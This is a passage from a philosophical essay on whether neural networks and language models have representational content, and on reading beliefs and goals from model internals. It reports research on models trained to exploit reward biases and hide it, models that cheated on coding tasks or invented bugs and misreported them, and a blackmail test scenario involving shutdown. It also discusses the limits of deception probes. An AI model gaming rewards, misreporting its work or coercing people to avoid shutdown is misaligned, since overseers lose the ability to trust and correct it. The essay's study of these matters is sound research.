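The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adjusted model and the earlier one, and β sets how strongly training penalizes the model for departing from its earlier behaviour. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons, but the standard still comes from people's preferences.

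Training on human ratings is much closer to the natural-origins account than pretraining is, because people treat some responses as better than others and the model changes as a result. In terms of the four steps, the raters enforce conformity, as the fruit gatherers did when they scolded each other. Arai and Tsugawa take this training as a source of norms for language models and propose that truth for a model is a kind of consensus. But if every rater wrongly preferred "Sydney", their theory would seem to make that answer true.

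The correction also goes only one way, since a rater doesn't have to give a reason and the model's replies can't change the rater's mind. This resembles the training of the bricklayer's child more than an argument about where the fruit is. Developers can also reward a model for results that a program checks, such as code that passes a test. That standard doesn't depend on what raters believe, but it isn't a social practice either. Hutto and Myin's last step seems to need a social practice in which people hold each other to a standard that none of them controls.

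### A claim withdrawn

Suppose a coding agent reports that all the tests pass, and a colleague replies that test 14 fails. The agent reruns the test, finds that it fails, writes that its report was wrong, and fixes the code. On the surface, this exchange has everything in the last step: a claim, a challenge, a check against the world and a withdrawal.

The agent might, however, be producing the kind of apology that usually follows a complaint. To find out, researchers could challenge 100 false reports and 100 true ones, using the same words each time. An agent that withdraws 95 of the false reports and 90 of the true ones is mostly reacting to the challenge. If it withdraws 95 false ones and only 5 true ones, its withdrawals depend on whether the reports are true. Researchers could also check whether it withdraws conclusions it based on a false report. If it had recommended releasing the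 software because all the tests had supposedly passed, it should withdraw that recommendation too.

Suppose the agent does well on both checks. Cappelen and Dever would count it as a speaker, and an inferentialist would have good reason to agree, since the agent now keeps track of what its claims commit it to. Someone who thinks content comes only from readers could still describe each message as a printed sentence, but that description would not explain why the second message replaced the first. Birhane and McGann would reply that the agent has nothing to lose. If an airline's chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the customer holds the airline, not the chatbot, to the promise.

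Responsibility for a claim also needs to last. A person who takes back a claim shouldn't repeat it later, but an agent without a memory may repeat it in the next conversation. This is a practical limit, since developers can give an agent lasting notes. A consistent agent with a memory would be a difficult case for radical enactivists. They could accept that it makes claims, or they could add a condition, such as being alive or having something at stake. Adding a condition would bring them closer to the original enactivists, and they would need to explain why truth and falsity depend on that condition.

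Wallis, who also works in the enactivist tradition, thinks language models "do" language without understanding it, because they have captured the practices of a culture and can predict what comes next in them. He attributes some of their failures, such as suggesting glue on pizza, to their lack of a body, since nobody who has tasted glue would find the idea appealing. An agent that runs tests to check its reports does somewhat more than predict, at least when the reports are about code.

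### From outputs to internal features

An agent's internal features might lack content even if its claims have it. A printing press can print a true sentence although none of its rollers is true or false. Similarly, Hutto and Myin think that content-involving cognition could have arisen in people through social practices "without changing the fundamental character of cognition", and that much of what an adult does still involves no content. By the same reasoning, the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku could help produce a true claim about Austin without having content themselves.

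Coelho Mollo (2015) argues in *Being clear on content* that Hutto and Satne's proposal has no room for a kind of content that is central to cognitive science and need not involve beliefs or desires. A language model's internal features are natural candidates for this kind of content. *Content, Control and Display* goes further and reverses the order of explanation, suggesting that people's practices of interpreting one another grew out of more complex control structures that already used representations.

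A feature might still inherit content from the claims it helps to produce. Suppose that the Texas features become active whenever the model produces or relies on the claim that a city is in Texas, that they lead it to infer what follows from the claim, and that they switch off when someone gets the model to retract it. They would play much the same role inside the model as the sentence "this city is in Texas" plays in conversation, and an inferentialist could attribute the same content to them. The rollers of a printing press have no such role, because they work the same way whatever sentence they print. Hutto and Myin could object that only the speaker is accountable to other people, and that a feature that switches off has merely stopped contributing to the claim.

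Either way, such content would come from language. It wouldn't extend to the Othello network, which makes no claims, and it wouldn't contradict radical enactivism. To refute Hutto and Myin with a language model, critics would have to show that the model's features had content before the model joined any practice of making claims, or would have had content even if it had never joined one.

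## Whether the findings can be explained without content

Hutto and Myin can answer each finding about neural networks in the same way. They can accept every correlation, structural similarity and causal effect that researchers have measured, along with the training history behind them, and deny only that the network's states have accuracy conditions. If this contentless reading explains as much as the original, content is an extra assumption, but anything that only the original explains is a reason to believe in content.

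### A published claim without content

The central claim of *Emergent World Representations*, about the Othello network, is a good test because the evidence for it is strong. In outline, it has four parts:

| With content | Without content |
|---|---|
| The network represents the board | Its activations vary systematically with the position that the moves produce |
| It represents E4 as black | Its activations have the pattern that normally goes with a black disc on E4 |
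| An edit makes it misrepresent E4 as white | An edit produces the pattern that normally goes with a white disc, although the disc is black |
| It then plays by the board it represents | It then favours moves that would be legal if the disc were white |

The third row loses the most when it is restated without content. If the network misrepresents E4, the activations are wrong, not the board. The replacement describes only a mismatch between them, which doesn't imply that either one is wrong. An enactivist can restore the difference by pointing out that training fitted the activations to the boards and not the reverse. The replacement then leaves out only the claim that the pattern is false. The fourth row mentions a board that doesn't exist, but that doesn't mean the activations describe such a board. A locksmith can likewise say that a miscut key would open some other lock without supposing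 that the key describes that lock.

Hutto and Myin doubt that anyone can still speak of "encoding" or "conveying" information that has no semantic properties. By that standard, a strict enactivist rewriting also shouldn't say that the network encodes the board or that its later layers read the code. Longer descriptions could replace these words too, but researchers would have to give up much of their working vocabulary.

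Segundo-Ortin and Hutto apply the strategy to brains. They draw on Anderson's theory that the brain reuses the same structures for many tasks, and suggest that it can temporarily reconfigure those structures to resemble relevant parts of the world without describing them.

### Habits in place of symbols

In *Rejecting Cognitivism*, Beckmann, Köstner and Hipólito (2023) offer a non-representational account of deep learning. They start from phenomenology, a philosophical tradition that describes experience from the first person and sets aside the question of what exists outside it. Their method, computational phenomenology, compares such descriptions with how trained networks work and leaves out the brain.

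One example Beckmann and colleagues use is Maurice Merleau-Ponty's description of a blind man with a cane. Once the man is used to the cane, he no longer works out the shapes of things from its pressure on his hand, because he perceives them at its tip. Merleau-Ponty says that past experience settles into habits like sediment in a liquid, instead of remaining as separate records. Beckmann and colleagues think training a neural network is similar. Each training example shifts the weights slightly, and all the weights then help to process every new input.

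Beckmann and colleagues criticize the review by LeCun and colleagues for claiming that networks "automatically discover the representations needed for detection or classification". In Beckmann and colleagues' terms, training gives the network habits of response that help it detect or classify things. The review's claim is easy to reword this way because it never required the representations to be true or false. Beckmann and colleagues also answer the argument that networks must use symbols because they run on digital computers. They say the numbers in memory don't explicitly stand for anything because no programmer chose what they should stand for.

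They argue mainly against symbols like those on a Turing machine's tape, each of which stands for one thing. They wrote that a decomposition of networks into operations on such symbols "seems nowhere near". That claim is harder to maintain now that researchers have swapped Texas features for California ones inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features are not strictly symbols, but "habit" is a vague word for a process whose parts researchers can exchange.

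Beckmann and colleagues' computational phenomenology sets aside the distinction between an agent and its environment. So, unlike Hutto and Myin's radical enactivism, it also can't explain a network's success by a match between the two.

### Content as a gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Egan treats vehicles as real and content as something theorists assign for their own purposes. Her simplest example is a device that adds. Theorists map its physical states to numerals, and the numerals to numbers. If the states for 2 and 3 cause the state for 5, and other sums work the same way, the device computes addition. The states would cause one another in the same way even if nobody had assigned them numbers.

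For Egan, the "theory proper" of an ability such as vision has three parts: the mathematical function that the system computes, the structures and processes that compute it, and an ecological component, which consists mainly of reliable correlations between internal states and the system's normal surroundings. She thinks these three parts are enough to explain why the system succeeds or fails. Content belongs to a "gloss" on the theory, which connects the mechanism to the ability that researchers set out to explain. It also helps them keep track of what the system is doing and can stand in for a mechanism they haven't yet found.

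The gloss theorists give a state depends on their purpose. Someone studying the frog's place in its environment may say that its state means "fly", while someone studying its visual system may prefer "small dark moving thing". Once a theorist chooses "fly", a state caused by a pellet is a misrepresentation. Egan explains in *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* that assigning content lets theorists sort the runs of a causal process into accurate ones and mistakes.

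Egan offers this as a way to keep content without solving the hard problem. She says a theory posits representations if it treats patterns of activity in a neural network's hidden units as causes and assigns them contents in a gloss. The Texas features would qualify as representations, but their content would come from the researchers' purposes, so they would not be a counterexample to radical enactivism.

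A commenter on Egan's summary objected that theorists can't choose which correlations matter without already interpreting what the system is doing. Egan replied that the ability theorists want to explain is described in terms of content, but the explanation need not be. Research on a network trained on Othello games gives some support to both. Researchers found a simple code for the board after asking whether the network distinguished "mine" from "yours", so thinking about what it might represent guided their search. But they still found a correlation and its effects, which fits Egan's reply.

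Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, call the two halves of Egan's view "uneasy bedfellows". One reason may be that, for her, a structure counts as a representational vehicle only if someone assigns it content. The structure and its effects are real either way, but whether it is a representation depends on the theorist.

### Fictions and syntax

A fictionalist would say that statements about a network's content are useful but not literally true. A researcher could then keep using the left-hand column of the Othello table while believing only the right-hand one. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, describes Egan's position as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism. Egan rejects the fictionalist label because fictional objects can't cause anything, whereas vehicles can. Someone who was a fictionalist only about content could accept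 both claims.

In the comments on Piccinini's post, Hutto called fictionalism a live option but doubted that it would work in the end, mentioning worries raised by the philosopher Mark Sprevak. In *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, Hutto and Myin discuss a related view, that talk of mental representations is just convenient labelling and involves no substantive claim about what content explains.

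Piccinini compares Hutto and Myin's proposal with the syntactic theory of mind that Stephen Stich set out in 1983. Stich proposed to explain behaviour by the formal properties and causal relations of inner states, not their meaning. *Making Too Many Enemies* cites him as a proponent of a non-semantic view of computation, on which computing doesn't require content. Piccinini thinks Stich failed to rid cognitive science of representation because the notion is too useful, and he sees little reason to return to Stich's theory.

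But Hutto and Myin's explanations include a system's relations to its surroundings, which a purely syntactic theory leaves out. If we describe several Othello networks only by their internal states and the effects of those states on one another, networks with different weights and architectures may seem to have little in common. To say that they have all learned the layout of the board, we have to mention the board, which Hutto and Myin can do.

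### The argument from success

The main objection to contentless explanation is that it can't account for patterns of success and failure. Desert ants are a clear example, which *Please Explain* (Walmsley, 2017) uses against radical enactivism. These ants often wander as they forage, then take an almost direct route back to the nest. In a 1981 experiment by Wehner and Srinivasan, ants walked to a feeder 20 metres from their nest. The researchers then moved them to a copy of the feeder several hundred metres away. The ants walked straight to where the nest would have been and began to search there.

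Suppose the feeder was 12 metres east and 16 metres north of the nest, which gives a direct distance of √(12² + 16²) = 20 metres. Whatever route an ant takes to the feeder, its movements add up to (12, 16), so the way home is (−12, −16). If someone carries it 300 metres east, it still walks 12 metres west and 16 metres south, and ends up 300 metres east of the nest. A defender of content such as Nicholas Shea could argue as follows:

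1. The ant gets home from many places, after many different outward journeys.
2. It also fails in a pattern, missing the nest by exactly the distance that someone carried it.
3. A list of causes inside the ant explains each step, but not what the successful journeys have in common or why the failures follow this pattern.
4. The explanation is that the ant represents where its nest is, accurately if it has walked all the way and inaccurately if someone has carried it.
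5. Content therefore explains something that a purely causal story misses.

*Prospects of enactivist approaches to intentionality and cognition* (Schlicht and Starzak, 2019) describes a more general version, which Kim Sterelny calls the "argument from success". People successfully explain and predict behaviour by saying what others believe and want, which suggests that beliefs and desires are part of the natural world.

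Premise 3 is a good objection to a theory confined to causes inside the ant, but a contentless explanation can also mention the nest. As the ant walks, one of its internal states changes in step with its distance and direction from the nest, and this state later steers it home. Carrying the ant breaks the match between the state and the ant's position. These facts explain the successes and predict the 300-metre miss, so the explanation in premise 4 is not the only one available. Segundo-Ortin and Hutto similarly say that structural similarity can explain success and failure without being true or false.

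Egan similarly objected that content explains nothing in Shea's theory. Shea (2019) responds to this objection, among the main challenges from his reviewers, in *Representation in Cognitive Science*. A defender of content could reply that a match counts as accuracy if the system relies on it and its absence explains failure, in which case Hutto and Myin would have only renamed content.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, develops a test from Egan's criteria. Content is essential to an explanation only if changing it would change what the system does or how it does it. Suppose one theorist reads the ant's state as "the nest is 20 metres that way" and another reads it as "walk 20 metres that way". The first reading is a description, which could be false, while the second is an instruction, which is neither true nor false. Switching between the readings changes nothing in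 the ant, but changing the match would send it somewhere else. So the match passes the test and the accuracy condition doesn't.

Heemskerk argues that content does help explain the findings of a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao. He says that what the system can discriminate and decode determines the contents of its states, so researchers can't choose whichever content is convenient. This is a good answer to Egan, but Hutto and Myin could accept that these abilities determine what a state responds to and still deny that the state describes anything.

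### Whether only associations are left

Walmsley doubts that radical enactivists can explain the ants' behaviour at all. He finds two kinds of explanation in their work. One is dynamical, in which equations describe how parts of a system change together. A well-known model of this kind describes how people moving both index fingers back and forth out of step abruptly switch to symmetrical movement as they speed up. Walmsley objects that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it, just as we can calculate a flagpole's height from its shadow even though the shadow doesn't explain the height.

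The other kind of explanation is historical, as in Degenaar and Myin's sideboard example. A history explains how a behaviour arose, but not the mechanism that produces it now. Walmsley argues that the only mechanisms enactivists suggest are stimulus-response associations, and that the limits of such mechanisms originally led psychologists to posit representations. The ants had no familiar landmarks to respond to, and no habit of walking home from the new location.

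This is a strong objection to any account that relies only on history and association. But keeping a running total of distance and direction isn't an association. The contentless strategy doesn't rule it out, since Segundo-Ortin and Hutto explicitly allow for inner structures that mirror the environment. The Othello network also goes beyond learned links between particular inputs and outputs when it responds to edited boards that no legal game could reach.

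However, an enactivist who accepts the running total is close to Walmsley's own position. Walmsley thinks cognitive science doesn't need demanding properties such as truth and reference. In his account, a structure stands in for something because of how the system uses it, and it has its effects through its physical form. Hutto and Myin could accept nearly all of this and object only to calling the structure a representation.

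### Whether the dispute is about words

Mark Rowlands argued in 2017 that asking whether minds contain representations is pointless, because any choice of the properties a representation must have is arbitrary. Hutto and Myin (2018), in *Much ado about nothing?*, agree that the general question is pointless, but think it becomes substantive once the participants specify what they mean. They choose the standard notion, on which a representation presents its object under a description, such as "fly" or "food". They claim that a theory without such states can explain just as much with fewer drawbacks. They also say that adopting it would be a revolutionary conceptual change, and they deny in their subtitle that the issue is "merely semantics".

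This is a good answer to anyone who thinks basic minds have representations of that kind. It is much weaker against Walmsley or *Representation in large language models*, because their definitions don't require a state to present its object under a description. If both sides accept the same inner structures and effects, much of their remaining disagreement is about wording.

If the two readings really disagree, they should also lead people to expect different findings. Existing results can't decide between them, because the contentless reading is compatible with every measured effect, but new results might. If the ant's state describes where the nest is, we might expect the ant to use it for other purposes too, such as turning back sooner when the nest is far away. We have less reason to expect this if the state is only an instruction for walking home. Similarly, if a network's activations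 describe the board, new tasks that depend on the board should be easier for the network to learn. The tests with randomly labelled Othello boards were roughly of this kind, and their results went against that expectation.

However, neither reading strictly implies its prediction. A note in a private code describes something even if only one person can use it, and a shadow can help people find both the time and north without describing either. These experiments would show how widely a system can use a state, which is weaker evidence about whether the state can be false.

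Researchers who adopt Hutto and Myin's notion of content might look for behaviour that depends on how a thing is described. But a dog that greets its owner's voice and barks at the owner in an unfamiliar hat might represent one person under two descriptions, or might simply be responding to two different cues. To support the explanation that involves content, researchers would need a case in which behaviour varies with the description and differences in cues or learning history don't explain the variation.

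## Reading beliefs and goals from model internals

If a language model's internal states have content, researchers could learn its beliefs and goals from those states without trusting its answers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* gives the example of a model that interviews job applicants. The model might cite applicants' skills to justify every recommendation while actually relying on race or gender. Researchers might be able to detect this from its activations, even though its explanations would not reveal it.

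A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its activations, but it is not a reliable substitute for them. Chalmers (2025) notes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a model's chain of thought often gives false reasons for its answer and is likely to leave out much of what produced it. He adds that reading the chain of thought suits only models that use one to reach their answers. In any other model, the chain would play no part in how the model works, so there is even less reason to expect it to reflect internal processes.

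### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers uses the term "propositional interpretability" for explaining an AI system in terms of its propositional attitudes. These are attitudes, such as belief or desire, towards propositions, such as that it is hot outside. Propositional interpretability requires identifying whole propositions, not only concepts, because a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". It also requires identifying the system's attitude to each proposition, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start one.

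Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Existing methods supply only parts of such a log. In 2022, researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, as one would expect if its belief had changed. But it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that nobody thought to look for. One with 34 million features, trained on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, had features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for just over half of London's 32 boroughs. But a list of active features doesn't show how the concepts combine.

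Feng and colleagues (2024), whose work Chalmers discusses, came closer to reading whole propositions. They used one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to match the names to the countries. From these they could read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The method works only for the kinds of proposition that researchers prepare it for, and it finds something like beliefs, not goals. To train a probe for goals, researchers would need activations from models whose goals they already knew.

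Chalmers proposes "generalized" attitudes that don't require a mind, to avoid arguing about whether AI systems have one. In this sense, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and aim at 70. This avoids disputes about consciousness, but not the dispute with Hutto and Myin, because the thermostat's state is still supposed to be true or false. Hutto and Myin could accept a trained system's goals more easily than its beliefs, since they think a system can be directed at a target without describing it. But a goal such as "make the user think the tests passed" is harder to understand this way, because it concerns what someone else believes.

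### Probes for truth

Early attempts to read beliefs from activations used truth probes. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann then noticed that the statements included no negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". According to *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, adding negations to a set of common facts reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had learned to detect something that coincided with truth only in the original kind of statement.

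Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid using labels by looking for a property that was logically consistent across statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found this method fragile too. Many properties besides truth are consistent in this way, such as being believed by most Westerners.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four conditions for a belief-like state, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

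| Condition | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | It marks many well-known facts as false |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent, covers combinations of statements and survives rewording | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
| Uniformity | Researchers can read it in the same way across subjects | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
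| Use | The model relies on it as one relies on a belief | Marking "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false doesn't affect the model's advice about rain |

The conditions work best together, since a state that tracks popular opinion might pass the tests for accuracy and coherence on well-known facts. There is some evidence against uniformity, as Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the direction for truth seemed to differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. But Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity mainly because it makes a state useful to researchers. A model could track truth differently in different subjects, so failing to find a single truth direction doesn't show that the model has no beliefs.

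They also acknowledge that, on many accounts of belief, a believer doesn't need an internal representation of truth. They look inside models because the usual behavioural tests are hard to apply. For example, economists can measure people's confidence by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model has no use for money. This reason for looking inside is weaker now that models carry out long tasks with tools, which gives researchers much more behaviour to study than a chatbot's answers did.

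### Words a model is ready to say

A newer method looks for concepts that a model could put into words. Gurnee and colleagues described it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information widely available for speech and reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts this part, which people can describe and control, with the automatic processes that adjust posture or breathing.

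The method, called the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in an activation would affect what the model says, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

Here h is the activation at that layer, h_final is the last layer's activation at the same word or a later one, and E is an average over 1,000 texts. To read an activation, they then calculated

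softmax(W · norm(Jh))

where norm rescales the numbers, W turns them into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation generally disposes the model to say, whether or not it says them on this occasion.

Some of these words name steps in the model's reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

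Another experiment shows why it can be hard to say what a model believes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped its direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French". When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages. By the condition of use, the altered state is belief-like for some tasks but not others.

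### Looking for planted objectives

Researchers can get around the lack of known goals by training a model to have one. Marks and colleagues had earlier trained a model to believe that the systems scoring its answers had certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to this model just as it began to answer ordinary prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?". "Reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words. Neither appeared there on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted objective.

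This is good evidence that the training left a detectable trace, but weaker evidence that the lens can reveal an unknown goal, because the researchers knew which words to look for. Most of the other top words were ordinary, such as "assistant" and "chat", and an auditor who didn't know the goal would have had to work out what "reward" and "bias" meant.

They also examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared often in this model's internals and almost never in those of a comparison model. But the words were already common after the model had been trained on documents about cheating, before the reinforcement learning in which it learned to cheat. The words may therefore reflect an association between coding and cheating rather than an intention to cheat.

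The word "fake" clearly illustrates the gap between concepts and attitudes. It appeared when one model read fabricated search results that someone had planted to mislead it, and when another model, having failed to find a bug in some software, decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word alone doesn't show whether a model is being deceived or deceiving someone else. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method yields a "bag of concepts" and doesn't show how the concepts fit together.

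"Fake" appeared again in a test in which Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Here it seemed to reflect that the scenario was artificial. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them its written reasoning described the situation as a test. After the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the model described the situation as a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused in most runs, for example on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

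The experiment revealed a risk that the model's normal behaviour had not. It is less clear that removing these directions changed one belief and nothing else. The altered model also differs slightly from the one people will use, so the 13 attempts don't show how often the original would blackmail someone in a real situation.

### Where a belief would be

On Raleigh's strong version of anti-representationalism, ascribing content to processes inside a system is a confusion, so a model contains no belief or goal for a probe to find. A truth probe may still predict which statements the model will endorse, and a deception probe may predict which conversations will end badly. But researchers have to validate each probe like any other predictor, by checking its predictions against what happens. They can't argue that it must work in a new setting because it has found the model's belief.

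The weak version is only that psychological explanations don't need content inside the head. A model might then have beliefs and goals, but they would belong to the whole system in its setting, including its tools and the people it deals with. Many people who believe in mental content could accept part of this. Chalmers notes that on popular theories, the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's environment, so even a complete record of a model's activations might not determine what it believes. He suggests adding facts about the environment to the record, or looking only for the part of content that doesn't depend on the environment.

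Dispositional accounts of belief fit the weak version well. On these accounts, believing that a passage is in Spanish means being disposed to speak, reason and act as if it were. After the swap, Sonnet 4.5 had only some of these dispositions. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls similar cases in people "in-between believing", where there may be no definite answer about what someone believes. An activation can help researchers predict how the model would behave in untested situations, but it isn't the belief itself.

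Interpretationists attribute to a system the beliefs and desires that make the best sense of it as a whole. Donald Davidson based interpretation on behaviour alone, and Dennett's approach is similar, while David Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts. After the swap, a follower of Davidson might decide that the model still takes the passage to be Spanish, since its fluent continuation would otherwise be hard to explain. They would then treat its answers about French as errors. A follower of Lewis could also consider that someone had just altered the model's activations. An interpretationist is therefore more likely than a dispositionalist to settle on one belief when the model's dispositions conflict.

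Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, also start with the whole system, but they deny that studying a model's mechanisms can help us discover its mental states. The blackmail experiment is a reason to doubt this. If mental states depend on what a system would do in other circumstances, an intervention that exposes a hidden disposition is relevant to them, even if the belief or goal isn't located in the part researchers altered.

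### A warning about an honest report

Suppose a model checks a company's expense claims and reports that two of them are false. The report is correct, and nothing in the model's behaviour seems dishonest. But a probe trained to detect deception gives a very high score while the model is writing the report.

A representationalist might start with the conditions in *Representation in large language models*. If the state carries information about deception and the model uses that information, the model probably represents deception. But the state might instead represent that the claims are false, or that the model is hiding something. To find out which, the representationalist would suppress the state and run the task again. If the state concerned the false claims, the model should become worse at spotting them. If it concerned the model's own concealment, the model might disclose something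 it had left out.

A radical enactivist would deny that the state has either of these contents, and would say only that training has tuned it to situations that involve deception, such as a file of false expense claims. On this view, whether the model is deceiving anyone depends on how it deals with people over time. To find out, the enactivist would change the situation, for example by including a false claim from the manager who controls the model, telling the model that nobody will check its work, and questioning it about anything it omits. They would also want to know which training examples shaped the state.

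An engineer could leave the question of content open and ask how often such warnings are right. Suppose 100 of 100,000 reports are deceptive, and the probe flags 95% of those and only 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 95 deceptive reports and 999 honest ones, so only about 9% of its warnings will be correct. The engineer would test the probe on new reports that people have already checked for deception, including many honest reports about fraud, because a probe that flags most of those is detecting the topic rather than deception.

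Suppose that suppressing the state makes the model mention a third false claim, submitted by the manager, that it had previously left out. The representationalist would conclude that the model probably knew about the claim and hid it. The enactivist would say that the state helped keep the system from reporting something it was otherwise ready to report. The engineer would count the warning as correct. All three would want to stop using the model for this work until someone fixed the problem, so their disagreement makes little practical difference in this case.

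Whether the state is a representation could matter more if the state had no effect in any test. The engineer and the enactivist would have little reason to worry about it. A representationalist might suspect that the tests had missed the situation in which the model would use the state, but couldn't establish that it was a representation, because their original conditions require a representation to play a part in behaviour.

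### What safety work can do without content

Many safety uses of model internals depend only on correlations and causes. An alarm can send suspicious conversations to a human reviewer. Developers can compare a model before and after a stage of training, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the model that learned to cheat. Developers can also alter activations to look for dangerous behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In the job interview example, they could test whether changing the information about an applicant's gender changes the recommendation, without deciding whether gender was the model's reason.

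Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give honest, principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They tested it on uninterrupted tasks in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to write a progress report. The model's average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the internal directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised it to 0.22. The researchers describe the training as shaping the model's thoughts, but it would be equally useful if it only changed the model's habits.

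Whichever view of content is right, the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a model is honest, because some behaviour doesn't depend on the concepts that the Jacobian lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass these concepts, much as the model's fluent Spanish did.

Other uses seem to need content, such as applying a truth probe to a question nobody can answer yet, like whether a new drug will prove safe. On the strong reading, the probe's score isn't the model's opinion, so it deserves only as much trust as the probe's record on similar questions supports. But a representationalist is not much better off in practice, because no theory of content can yet reliably tell whether the probe is detecting what the model takes to be true or what it expects experts to say. Both sides would need to test the probe on cases where the experts turned out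 to be wrong.

A literal thought log also requires the model's internal states to have content, since each entry gives a proposition and the model's attitude towards it. Without such content, the log could still be a convenient summary of what the model is likely to do, but a wrong entry would be a bad prediction rather than a mistake about what the model thinks.

The claim that a model lied is the hardest to give up. To lie is, roughly, to assert something one believes to be false. Williams and colleagues list it as an open question whether leading models have the mental states that lying requires. On the weak reading, a model could lie if the system as a whole makes claims that conflict with its beliefs, but a probe reading would be only part of the evidence. On the strong reading, no internal state can provide the necessary belief, though developers could still establish that the model's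 statement was false, that it gave a correct answer in other settings, and that a particular internal state caused the difference. Those findings would justify withdrawing the model, but not accusing it of lying.
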